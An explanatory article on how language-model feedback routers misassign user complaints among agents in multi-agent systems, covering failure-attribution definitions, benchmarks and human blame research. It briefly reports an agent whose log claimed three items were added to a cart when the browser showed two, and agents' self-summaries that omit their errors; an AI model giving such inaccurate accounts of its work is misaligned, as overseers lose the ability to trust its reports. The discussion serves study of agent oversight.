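# Misattributed blame when a language model routes human critiques to the wrong agent

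## How a complaint about several agents reaches one of them

Misrouted blame is an error in multi-agent AI systems in which a language model assigns a person's complaint about a result to an agent that did not cause the fault. Developers or software then change that agent and leave the one at fault unchanged.

An agent is a language model, sometimes with a role and tools, that does one part of a larger task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its initial instructions, its conversation so far, and its ability to act through tools such as a search engine. It defines a multi-agent system as a collection of agents that work together under some coordinating scheme. A critique is a person's complaint or correction, in ordinary language, about what such a system did. The feedback router, or router, is the language model that decides which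 agent a critique concerns. Misrouting occurs when the router sends a critique to an agent that is not responsible for the fault.

### The refund example

A hypothetical customer-service system has three agents. A planner reads the customer's message and decides what to do, a retriever looks up the shop's policy, and a writer composes the answer. The shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14, but its document store still holds both policies. Twenty days after buying a pair of headphones, a customer asks whether she can return them. The planner requests the refund policy, the retriever fetches the old one, and the writer tells her that she has until day 30. She sends the headphones back, and when the shop refuses the refund, she writes that "the assistant lied."

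The retriever made the mistake. The writer works from the retriever's output and repeated it faithfully, but the customer saw only the writer's sentence. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a user's negative comment and labels the earlier steps of the run. It separates the step that introduced an error (the origin) from the steps that passed it on and the step where the user could see it (the manifestation). In the refund case, the search is the origin and the reply is the manifestation. A router that considers only what the customer pointed to will stop at the reply and send the complaint to the writer.

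### Why a language model does the sorting

An employee could settle the refund case by reading the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. With three agents and one lookup, the trace might fill a page. Real traces are much longer, and the multi-agent ones that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged over 15,000 lines. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a tool for inspecting the work of coding agents and reports a mean length of 144,587 lines for one set of logs the tool handles. For agents that carry out long searches, *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports a mean of 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a maximum of 476,600.

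People who do read traces miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with twelve participants. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer even though a person was supervising. A redesigned display in the third study helped people find errors faster but barely improved their final judgments, and participants who missed an error felt surer that the agent was right. The samples were small, but everyone in the first study worked at a large technology firm and already knew such agents, so an ordinary support desk would be unlikely to do better. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who described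 spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the manual search for the responsible agent inefficient and unscalable.

Sending every complaint to every agent would avoid the search for the one at fault, but "the assistant lied" gives the planner almost nothing it could use and might make the writer less likely to rely on policy pages that are correct. Dividing the credit or blame for a shared result among those who produced it is called credit assignment. If the blame were a numerical penalty and complaints were plentiful, the problem would partly solve itself, because the planner takes part in good answers as well as bad ones and its undeserved penalties would tend to average out.

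Complaints are scarce. In 40,000 sampled sessions, *UXBench* (2026) found 65 clicks on a dislike button and 199 complaints, compared with 10,337 cases of a user repeating a request. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), an account of a deployed assistant, also reports that few users give feedback and that those who do are not representative.

The few critiques that arrive are worth using, though. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. The comment raised the share of resolved issues from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller. An LLM judge, a language model that grades output in place of a person, produced those scores, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.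 It agreed with them far better on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, where the comment raised the smaller model's share from 43 to 78 percent. The study did not involve choosing among agents, but it shows why a developer would rather sort critiques than throw them away.

### From the complaint to the change

What the router can infer depends first on its input. If it receives only the complaint, its clues are the word "assistant" and an accusation of dishonesty, and both point to the writer.

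It may also receive reports in which the agents summarize their own work. The retriever's report might read "found the refund policy" and the writer's "answered from the policy." Both would be true, but both would omit that the page was out of date. Reports can also be false. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

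The full trace provides more information because it includes the page itself. But a router can't identify the page's "30 days" as an error without the current limit of 14 days, which the customer never mentioned, so a complaint that includes the right answer is much easier to trace.

Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, work through a case of that easier kind, which comes close to the refund example. A finance assistant checks a $45,000 invoice against a written procedure that requires extra review only above $50,000. The company has since lowered the threshold to $25,000. Every tool runs without an error, the payment goes out, and an internal audit objects. The user returns to complain and states the new threshold. The diagnosis then proceeds as follows:

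- One model detects the dissatisfaction, and another reduces the complaint to a difference between what the user expected and what she got.
- The second model reads the trace backward from the reply, looking for the earliest step that conflicts with the expected result. It gives the lookup of the old procedure a score of 0.85; the next highest step gets 0.15.
- A third model opens the procedure, searches for the current policy, confirms the conflict and proposes a corrected text for a person to approve.

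The invoice case is a constructed illustration. In a test on 60 simulated conversations, the system named the right step 72.7 percent of the time. It chose among the documents, tools and instructions of a single assistant, not among several agents, but the reasoning needed is the same. In the invoice case, several later steps ignored warning signs, and the old procedure explains why.

In a chain of agents, a router can assign blame in more than one way. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a retriever and an answer-writing agent. If the retrieved text is right but the answer is wrong, the fault is local to the writer. If the text is wrong and the answer follows it, the fault is upstream, meaning earlier in the chain. If the text is incomplete and the writer invents the rest, both agents need correcting. The refund complaint belongs upstream. A router may also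 be able to abstain by answering that the cause is unknown or shared.

The complaint is then used to change the agent it was routed to. The mildest change is an edit to the agent's prompt, the text that a model receives before it produces its output, including its standing instructions. In *LangMARL* (2026), one model writes a separate critique for each agent, and other models turn those critiques into revised instructions. Developers can also correct an agent's stored memory, the notes and documents it consults, as with the finance procedure. Or they can adjust the reward, a number that scores behavior so that training can make high-scoring behavior more common. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to assign a person's comments to particular agents, or to all of them, and convert the comments into rewards. Training on rewards changes the model's weights, the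 internal numbers that determine what it produces. A misrouted complaint may be much harder to undo once it has changed the weights, because there is no bad instruction that someone can read and delete.

### Where the blame goes astray

The person complaining can blame the wrong agent. The refund customer does so unknowingly, because by "the assistant" she means whatever wrote the reply. A wrong accusation doesn't necessarily prevent a correct diagnosis. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents written trouble tickets about computer networks, some of which named a healthy device as faulty or stated the wrong cause. These misleading tickets changed the agents' accuracy by less than three percentage points compared with accurate ones, but the agents could probe the network to check. A router that has only a finished trace cannot rerun the retriever's search, so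 the result is encouraging mainly for systems that allow some kind of live check.

The router can also pick the wrong agent when the customer hasn't blamed a specific one. Huang and colleagues describe three ways this can happen, and the refund system can illustrate each. In "signal blockage," the retriever receives only a vague request to be more accurate and keeps returning the old page. In "downstream over-correction," the writer receives an order to stop giving wrong deadlines but has no source for the right one, so it can comply only by guessing or refusing to answer. In "upstream pollution," the error is instead the writer's. It misreads the 14-day policy that the retriever correctly found, but the router sends the correction to the retriever.

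The true cause may not be on the router's list. If the shop had never updated its document store, the store would have held only the old policy. The retriever would have returned the best page available, and the fault would lie with the upkeep of the store. Or a setting might keep last month's search results in use, or the customer might have asked about the wrong order. A router that must choose among planner, retriever and writer will be wrong in all these cases, however well it reasons.

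Some designs therefore offer more choices for where to assign fault. A diagnostic tool distributed with *tau bench*, a test for customer-service agents, assigns it to the user, the agent or the environment. *SkillEvo* (2026) sorts failed support tickets by who can repair them. Missing or stale knowledge calls for an edit to the agent's written guidance, but a missing tool or a permission problem does not. A further category covers noise in the evaluation. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that serves a food-delivery company, also allows for faulty tools, infrastructure and judges, and keeps an "unknown" label.

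These errors are easy to confuse because they can all lead to the same new line in the writer's instructions. That line could appear because a customer blamed the writer, a router ignored the retriever's page, or a list omitted the document store. To tell these errors apart, an investigator needs to know whom the customer blamed, what information the router was given, and what actually went wrong.

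### False complaints and misdirected questions

A critique can also be false, which is a separate problem from misrouting. If the writer had correctly said 14 days and the customer had misremembered it, no agent would be at fault. AI agents that look for faults do not always check whether anything went wrong. When Tseng and colleagues submitted tickets about healthy networks to three agents, the worst diagnosed a fault in 24 percent of the tickets and the best in 11 percent. Computer networks are only an analogy for teams of language models, but a router whose sole task is to name the agent at fault could make the same mistake.

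Other critiques apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later objects that it should be vegan. The objection is a new request phrased as a correction, and no agent failed. In their collection of real conversations, a model judged that only 47.9 percent of the negative feedback should apply to every user who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1 percent of the model's verdicts in a sample. Changing an agent for everyone in response to the remaining feedback would impose one user's wishes on the others, even if the router had picked the agent best able to satisfy those wishes.

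"Router" is also a common AI term for software that chooses which model answers a user's question, often to save money on easy questions. A feedback router acts later, after someone has complained. But the earlier choice can cause the complaint. Suppose the software sent the refund question to a model meant for delivery problems, and that model guessed at the deadline. The cause would be the software that chose the model, which is missing from a list of planner, retriever and writer.

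## What makes an agent the right one to blame

In the refund example, the retriever fetched an expired policy and the writer repeated it accurately. The writer would have given the right deadline if it had received the current policy. By any sensible standard, the retriever is at fault, so a router that sent the critique to the writer would be wrong. Two small changes to the example make it much less clear which agent is at fault.

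In case A, the retriever returns both policies with the expired one on top, and the writer copies the first deadline it finds without checking the dates. Either agent could have prevented the error. If the retriever had returned only the current policy, the writer would have copied "14 days." If the writer had checked the dates, it would have found the current 14-day deadline further down.

In case B, the retriever returns only the expired policy, and the writer ignores whatever page it receives and copies "30 days" from a sample reply in its instructions. Both agents must work correctly to fix the error, because the writer would ignore even a correct page, and if it did use the page it received, it would be using the expired policy. The planner does its job in both cases.

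### The decisive error

Most tests of failure diagnosis in multi-agent systems use a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving every earlier step unchanged, turns the failed run into a success. The responsible agent is the one that made the earliest decisive mistake.

Both mistakes in case A are decisive. The rule selects the retriever only because it acted earlier; its error was no worse than the writer's. A router that named the writer would be marked wrong, even though correcting the writer's mistake alone would have been enough.

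Whether case B has a decisive error depends on how one reads the definition's clause that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness." If the later agents rerun unchanged, as they would in a test on a working system, there is no decisive error, because neither correction helps alone. If the adjustment also fixes the writer's habit, the retriever's error is decisive. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to joint faults by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. This works for tasks with graded scores, but a refund deadline is either right or wrong, and in case B neither correction alone reduces the failure.

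*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the step to blame as the one at which failure becomes inevitable. In case A that step is the writer's reply, because a careful writer could still have given a correct answer after the poor search. In case B it is the search, because no reply based on the expired page could have been correct. Different agents are therefore to blame in case A under the two published definitions.

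### Measures that divide the blame

Other standards give every agent a number. One is the difference reward, which is the team's result minus what the result would have been if a default action had replaced that agent's action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) presents it as a remedy for shared rewards, which don't show what each agent's action contributed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* applied an early form to 168 simulated agents deciding about visits to a bar that could get too crowded. Subtracting the second result removed much of the noise from the other agents' choices.

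Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the default is the correct action. In case A each agent gets 0 − 1 = −1. In case B each gets 0 − 0 = 0, so both look blameless. These scores depend heavily on the default. If the default is silence instead, and the writer in case A declines to answer when it has no page, the retriever's score rises from −1 to 0. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* acknowledges this difficulty and mentions an alternative that compares an action with the average of what the agent would usually do.

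The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups can share what they produce together. Imagine correcting the three refund agents one at a time and noting how much the score rises with each correction. An agent's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In symbols, with n agents and v(S) as the score when the agents in the set S are correct, agent i receives

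φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out agent i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before it.

Three agents can be put in six orders. In case A, the point goes to the retriever or the writer, whichever comes earlier. In case B, it goes to whichever of the two comes later. Each of them comes before the other in three of the six orders, so in both cases each gets one half and the planner gets nothing.

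Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this rule to divide a group's blame among its members and show that it is the only rule with a particular set of desirable properties. For instance, agents that play the same role get equal shares, and the shares add up to the total. But a developer can't tell from an even split whether to repair one agent or both.

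In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before a change by that agent alone would alter the outcome. In their election example, a candidate who wins 6–5 would have lost if any one supporter had switched, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote can change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

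In case A the answer already depends on each agent, so each gets 1. In case B one agent must improve before the other makes any difference, so each gets 1/2. The numbers in case A add up to 2, and *AUDITA* (2026), which applies the measure to autonomous multi-agent systems, stresses that they are not shares of a total. Halpern's later account, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), acknowledges that the formula is naive and suggests 1/2ᵏ for some settings, which gives the same result when only one other change is needed.

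Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame also depends on what someone knew. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. By analogy, a language model's blame depends on what it could tell from its input. The writer in case A had the dates in its input, while the writer in the original story had no sign that the page was out of date.

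In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) replay a failed case with corrections and list every smallest set of corrections that makes it succeed, instead of naming a single culprit. Case A has two such sets, the retriever alone and the writer alone, while case B has one set containing both. In a pilot with 24 cases and four agents, their method recovered every list exactly and cut the average number of model calls from 21 to 10. Replaying one event at a time missed the joint repairs. The pilot was small, and the method tries only single events and pairs, so it would miss a fault shared by three agents.

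| Standard | Original story | Case A: either fix works | Case B: both fixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Retriever | Retriever | None |
| Step where failure becomes inevitable | Retriever | Writer | Retriever |
| Difference reward, with the correct action as default | Retriever −1, writer 0 | −1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | Retriever 1, writer 0 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
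| Degree of responsibility | Retriever 1, writer 0 | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Smallest sufficient repairs | Retriever | Retriever, or writer | Retriever and writer together |

The last row is the most useful for counting misrouted complaints. If a router names the writer in case A, it seems harsh to call that an error, because correcting the writer would have worked. In case B, correcting the writer is only half of the repair, so a developer who follows a router that names only the writer will see no improvement.

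### Why deleting an agent misleads

Removing an agent and rerunning the system to see how much worse the result gets is an unreliable way to assign blame. Without the retriever, the refund writer receives a question but no policy page, which never happens in normal use. The writer might decline to answer, which removes the false promise and makes the retriever look harmful, or it might guess "30 days," which makes the retriever look innocent. Both results show how the writer handles a missing page and reveal very little about the harm done by fetching the wrong one.

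In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. If later agents read an agent's message, deleting it changes the range of inputs they receive, and the resulting error doesn't shrink with more runs, because every run repeats the same artificial situation. They also measured the effect in a chain of three agents solving mathematics problems, by blanking the first agent's message at 150 points. At the 52 points where that message had the most influence and its wording affected success, deletion raised or lowered the success rate by an average of 20 percentage points. Each estimate came from a limited number of runs, so chance explains part of that figure.

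The error is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. But it differs between agents, so it can distort the comparison of agents that a router has to make.

Redundancy can also hide an agent's importance. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that if two agents supply the same essential information, removing either one changes little, so both appear unimportant. They also found agents that contributed little content but could bring down the whole system when their output was corrupted, so an agent's usual contribution is a poor guide to the damage it can do.

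Their own method avoids deletion. A language model reads one trace, maps which pieces of information support the final answer, and computes Shapley values from the map. On 50 medical questions, its ranking of agents was close to the exact one (rank correlation 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of its larger errors came in situations structured like cases A and B, where it overlooked alternative routes to the same result or penalized agents unevenly when several had failed together.

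Chen and colleagues replace a message instead of deleting it. They return to the moment before the agent spoke, insert another message it could plausibly have written, and let the later agents finish. In the refund system, that would mean giving the writer the current policy. The comparison is fair only if the trace records everything the agents read, and a replay can't restore a website that has since changed. Long chains are also hard to measure. When the researchers split their runs in half and ranked the first agent's alternative messages separately in each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The first of those ten agents only restated the problem, and its wording made almost no difference to the outcome. Replacement doesn't resolve case B either, because a correct page changes nothing while the writer ignores it.

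### From one verdict to a signal for each message

If blame is used for training, an agent needs to learn which of its messages to change. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn a single score for a whole run into a positive or negative signal for each message. In its running example, a planner, a database agent and an analyst answer a question about data, and an evaluator scores the final output between 0 (failure) and 1.

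After a success, the method computes each agent's Shapley value by replaying the run with stand-ins for some of the agents. A stand-in may be a fixed reference model or may do nothing, and in the latter case the objection to deletion applies. A judge then labels each of an agent's messages +1, 0 or −1, according to whether the message pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution. If the agent sent k messages, one with label s receives this fraction of the agent's value:

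1/k + λ(s − average label),

where λ, which is at most 1/2, controls how much the labels matter. Take an agent with a value of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, and set λ to 1/2. The messages receive 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.6. If the agent harmed the team and its value is −0.6, the signals become −0.5, −0.2 and +0.1, and the message that worked against the agent's harmful tendency earns a reward.

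A complaint about a wrong answer usually concerns a failure, and the method does not use Shapley values for failures. The shares in cases A and B added up to 1 because they divided the gain from correcting the agents. Yang and colleagues instead divide the score that the team achieved. After a failure that score is zero, so the shares would sum to zero and could punish an agent that tried to repair the damage.

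Their method instead looks for the earliest harmful message. A judge reads the first half of the run and decides whether the run is still on track, then repeats the check, halving the stretch to search each time, so a run of 16 messages needs about four checks. The harmful message and a better alternative form a training pair, which trains the agent to prefer the alternative. Another judge gives credit to later messages that tried to steer the run back.

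This search is reliable only if a run that has gone off track stays off track. If a repair succeeds and a new mistake follows, the search could end up in the wrong place. In case B, the training pair would also improve only the retriever's search and leave the writer's habit unchanged. The paper contains no experiments, so how much either problem matters in practice is unknown.

### How far experts disagree

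All of these standards assume that someone can recognize a mistake. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the failed runs in their dataset, Who&When, and discuss the doubtful ones until they agreed. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. Nine of those runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents shared the fault. In one example, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. Uncertain labels can distort the scores of the models being tested. GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

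*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreement instead of resolving it. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs from 121 system configurations working on general assistant tasks. A hand-built system produced 169 of the runs, which average 33 steps, and automatically generated teams produced the other 120, which average 8 steps. After interviews and a trial, the researchers hired three annotators whose relevant experience ranged from five to more than ten years. Each annotator worked separately, read every run in full, marked every step that helped cause the failure, and wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done. The annotation took about 346 hours.

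Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. Some of the disagreement reflects different ideas of a sound strategy. In the paper's illustration, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is content for them to start by writing code. Some of it may only reflect one expert's lower threshold for calling a step a mistake. Two experts who mark different steps may still blame the same agent, so they probably disagree less about where to send a complaint, though the experts had no complaints to work from.

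To test language models, the researchers ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had marked them. Each model diagnosed the run three times to produce its own ranking. A score of 1 means the model put the steps in the experts' order, and errors near the top lower the score most. On the longer, hand-built runs, six models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the shorter runs, they scored between 0.39 and 0.79, compared with 0.31 for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both. Combining models from different developers raised the top scores to 0.50 and 0.82. GPT-5.1, one of the tested models, graded the written explanations and gave averages between 6.1 and 8.3 out of 10.

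The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability at diagnosis because they accepted only one answer. Rejecting reasonable answers does have that effect, and the models clearly do better than chance. But MP-Bench changed the runs, the labels and the scoring method together, so comparing its results with older ones can't show how much each change contributed. The researchers also recommend some randomness in the models' answers to bring out different perspectives, yet GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 both with the usual randomness and with none. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

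### The agent at fault and the best place for a repair

Correctly identifying the agent at fault in one run doesn't settle what a developer should change before the next. *DAAF* (2026) draws this distinction using an example close to the refund case, in which an agent keeps returning outdated policy information. In the original refund case, the retriever is at fault, but removing the expired page from the store would protect every agent that reads from it. In case A, teaching the writer to check dates might be the better fix, since the writer would also catch old pages from other sources.

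Ma and colleagues show that changing what one agent does can repair a failure that another agent caused. Their system changes only the coordinating agent's plan and its instructions to the others, even when another agent made the mistake. On two sets of general assistant tasks, it turned 18 and 28 percent of failed attempts into successes. They also found failures that several different changes could each repair. Better instructions could not fix some faults, such as a browsing agent's lack of a search function.

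Considering only the agents can be expensive when the true cause lies outside them, as with a neglected document store. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) describes tests on financial agents in which the researchers planted faults in the surrounding infrastructure. A diagnostic model that included only the agents' steps attributed $114,383.40 of losses to the agents' decisions, but repairing those decisions recovered none of the money. Once the model included the infrastructure, the smallest sufficient repair recovered the full avoidable loss and took an average of 2.3 replays per case to find, compared with 280.1 to divide the blame among all messages. The method needs an environment where faults can be replayed, which many products don't have, but the difference in replays suggests that a developer who only wants to prevent a repeat can skip the exact division of blame.

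Testing repairs one at a time can make a necessary repair look useless. *DAAF* reports that 11.36 percent of changes affected the result when made in isolation, compared with 31.02 percent when changes were combined. A developer facing case B could correct the retriever, see the same wrong deadline, and discard a change that the system needed.

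## Whom people blame when they complain

Even after choosing a standard of fault, a developer has to start from the complaint, and the person who wrote it may have blamed the wrong party before any model reads it. The refund customer, for example, accused the only agent whose words she saw. Psychologists and safety researchers have studied similar accusations among people when several parties contributed to a bad result.

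### The bearer of bad news

The refund writer passed on bad information that it did not produce. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people judge someone in a similar position. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of the designs. In one, participants could win $2 depending on whether a number picked from a hat was odd or even. A research assistant picked the number and handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than the winners did, although the colleague had no influence on the draw.

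The dislike did not spread to other people who were present. In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital appointment with two nurses, one who gave them the result of a skin biopsy and one who was there to schedule a follow-up. Bad news lowered participants' ratings of only the nurse who delivered it.

Some participants also suspected the messenger of bad intentions, as the refund customer did when she used the word "lied." To win 50 cents, they guessed whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought that the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would fail. John and colleagues found that people disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected and less when they knew that the messenger meant well.

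People can dislike a messenger without blaming them. A passenger may dislike the airline employee who announces a delay and still know that the employee didn't cause it. One of the experiments also found that people rated messengers as less competent, which is closer to what a developer would act on, but none of the experiments show how often people name the messenger as the cause. The findings still suggest that a router should give little weight to the tone of an accusation, because a customer who writes angrily about a lie may only have had an unwelcome surprise.

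### Customers who deal with several companies

In *Please Arrive On Time*, Nozari and Alavi (2026) analyzed more than 11 million purchases by 500,000 customers of a large e-commerce platform to estimate how late delivery affects a product's rating. Late delivery lowered ratings by an average of 0.4, and by up to 0.6 in some categories. It also made customers more likely to leave a rating, so late deliveries disproportionately influence a product's score.

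Early delivery lowered ratings too, by an average of 0.2, and few people would call an early parcel anyone's fault. Lower ratings after a late delivery therefore don't necessarily mean that customers blame the product for the courier's delay. Some of the effect may be annoyance, which customers express through whatever rating form they are given. A dislike button under a chatbot's answer is ambiguous in the same way, because a user might press it when the answer was correct but slow.

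Food delivery raises the question of blame more directly, because a restaurant cooks the meal and a separate platform usually delivers it. *It's all your fault!* (2024) describes two online studies in which people read about orders that went wrong. In the first, which had 512 participants, people held the restaurant more responsible than the platform for wrong or missing items, cold food and leaking containers. They may well be right about missing items, because the restaurant usually packs the bag. Cold food is harder to judge, because either company could have let it sit.

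Customers also blame different parties for different kinds of failure. Restaurant Business, a trade publication, reported a survey for the marketing firm Zion & Zion in which 36.9 percent of dissatisfied customers blamed the delivery service for a late order, while just over half blamed the restaurant for a missing or wrongly prepared dish. Only 24.5 percent blamed the restaurant for food at the wrong temperature. These customers seem to have assigned blame by considering who controls what, as a good router would.

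The second study in *It's all your fault!*, an experiment with 252 participants, tested whether more information changes whom people blame. Some orders carried a time stamp showing when the restaurant had received and packed them. The stamp shifted blame away from the restaurant and made people more willing to order again. An AI product could similarly show the refund customer which policy page the writer had used and the page's date. She might then complain about the page, which would be a far better clue to the source of the error.

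A time stamp also comes from one of the parties that may be at fault, and a restaurant that packed the food promptly may still have packed it cold. Agents' summaries of their own work have the same problems.

### People who share a task with a machine

Many AI systems include a person, such as an employee who approves refunds. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this person can take the blame for the technology's failures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography. Elish examined accidents and the press coverage that followed, and found that attention shifted from the automation, and the people who controlled it at a distance, to operators with limited knowledge and control.

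Case studies can't show how common this is. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in five studies of invented crashes, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In each of the main stories, a car had a primary driver and a secondary driver whose job was to step in when the primary erred. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian always died. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how blameworthy each driver was and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

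When both drivers made a mistake, participants in all five studies blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study, which had 786 participants. It fell to 11 points when the story looked like a real newspaper article, and to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The representative sample is the best guide to what the public thinks, and its 2.6-point gap is a small effect.

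The researchers also found that a machine in the primary role scored 57 for blame when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it behaved identically in both cases. People therefore seem to blame a machine less when a human can share the blame.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, by about 64 points in the first study, whether it was a human or a machine. They did not consistently blame whoever acted last. When both drivers made mistakes, the secondary driver's ratings ranged from 7 points below the primary driver's to 2 points above. These participants knew exactly what each driver had done, but the refund customer knew nothing about the retriever. Her accusation therefore probably stems more from what she could see than from the writer's place at the end of the chain.

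In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants blamed the driver most even though they recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. A router that chooses only among AI agents cannot send a critique to a human, so this bias toward blaming the human matters most in products where an employee approves or sends what the agents produce. A customer might blame the employee for a deadline that came from the document store.

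### Reports by people who were there

Professionals inside a system know more about it than customers do, so one might expect them to look beyond the nearest person when assigning blame. For *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports* (2017), Cooper, Edwards and colleagues read 2,148 reports from primary health care in England and Wales. They counted a report as blaming someone if it contained a judgment that a person was at fault. A second reader checked a tenth of the sample and agreed closely with the first.

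About 45 percent of the reports blamed a person. In 36 percent of all reports, the health worker who wrote the report blamed someone else, and in another 6 percent the worker passed on a third party's accusation. The worker admitted being at fault in only 28 reports, or about 1 percent. The sample gave extra weight to severe harm and recent incidents, so these shares may not hold for incidents in general.

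In one report, a terminally ill patient arrived at an emergency department with a pump that supplied pain relief. A doctor removed it, and the patient was left in pain for hours. The reporter listed the doctor's failings at length, including a complete lack of knowledge. Cooper and colleagues point out that the report doesn't mention whether the department was busy or whether the doctor had suitable training. By contrast, nobody was blamed in another report, in which a computer printed the dose of a heart drug as half a tablet when the prescription called for one and a half.

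The researchers did not investigate the incidents, so the accusations may have been correct, and the doctor may have been careless. More than half of the reports blamed no one. The study does show that a person close to an incident can write a detailed account of who did what and still leave out the conditions that made the mistake likely. Reports that listed contributing factors also blamed other people more often than reports that didn't, in 50 percent of cases compared with 36 percent.

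Cooper and colleagues suggest two reasons. People tend to attribute their own mistakes to circumstances and other people's mistakes to behavior, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Workers may also write reports to protect themselves, and many of the accusations came in response to a complaint or in anticipation of one. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of practice in the English health service, describes focus groups in mental health care where many participants thought the main purpose of incident reports was to assign blame. Staff at three ambulance services, however, said their reporting culture had improved over time.

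The way an organization asks about a failure can influence the answer. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) argue in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* that the causes found in formal accident investigations reflect the assumptions in the investigators' manuals. Research on medical errors has a similar problem. *Blame the Patient, Blame the Doctor or Blame the System?* brings together qualitative studies of safety in primary care and sorts most of their explanations into those three groups.

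A complaint form with the question "Which agent failed?" would build in a similar assumption, because it invites people to name one agent even when two shared the fault, as in case B. Political theorists describe a related "problem of many hands", in which it is hard to hold any one person responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. If the form only allows one name, the developer who reads the answers can't see that difficulty.

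### How far the pattern goes

People tend to blame whoever is visible and close to the bad result, and when a person and a machine both err, they blame the person somewhat more. The studies give stronger evidence for these tendencies than for people blaming the wrong party. The messenger in the $2 draw was innocent, and the car stories specified who had erred. But the health reports and the food orders don't establish who was at fault, and none of these studies measured how often ordinary complaints name the wrong party, so a developer can't discount accusations by some fixed percentage.

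Nor did any of the researchers ask people to choose among several AI agents, which users may not even know exist.

### What users tell an AI system

Much user feedback contains no accusation. In the *UXBench* sample, repeated requests far outnumbered complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort negative feedback in real conversations into four types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing it out without one, and asking for clarification. All four concern the answer or the request, and there is no separate type for explaining how the mistake happened.

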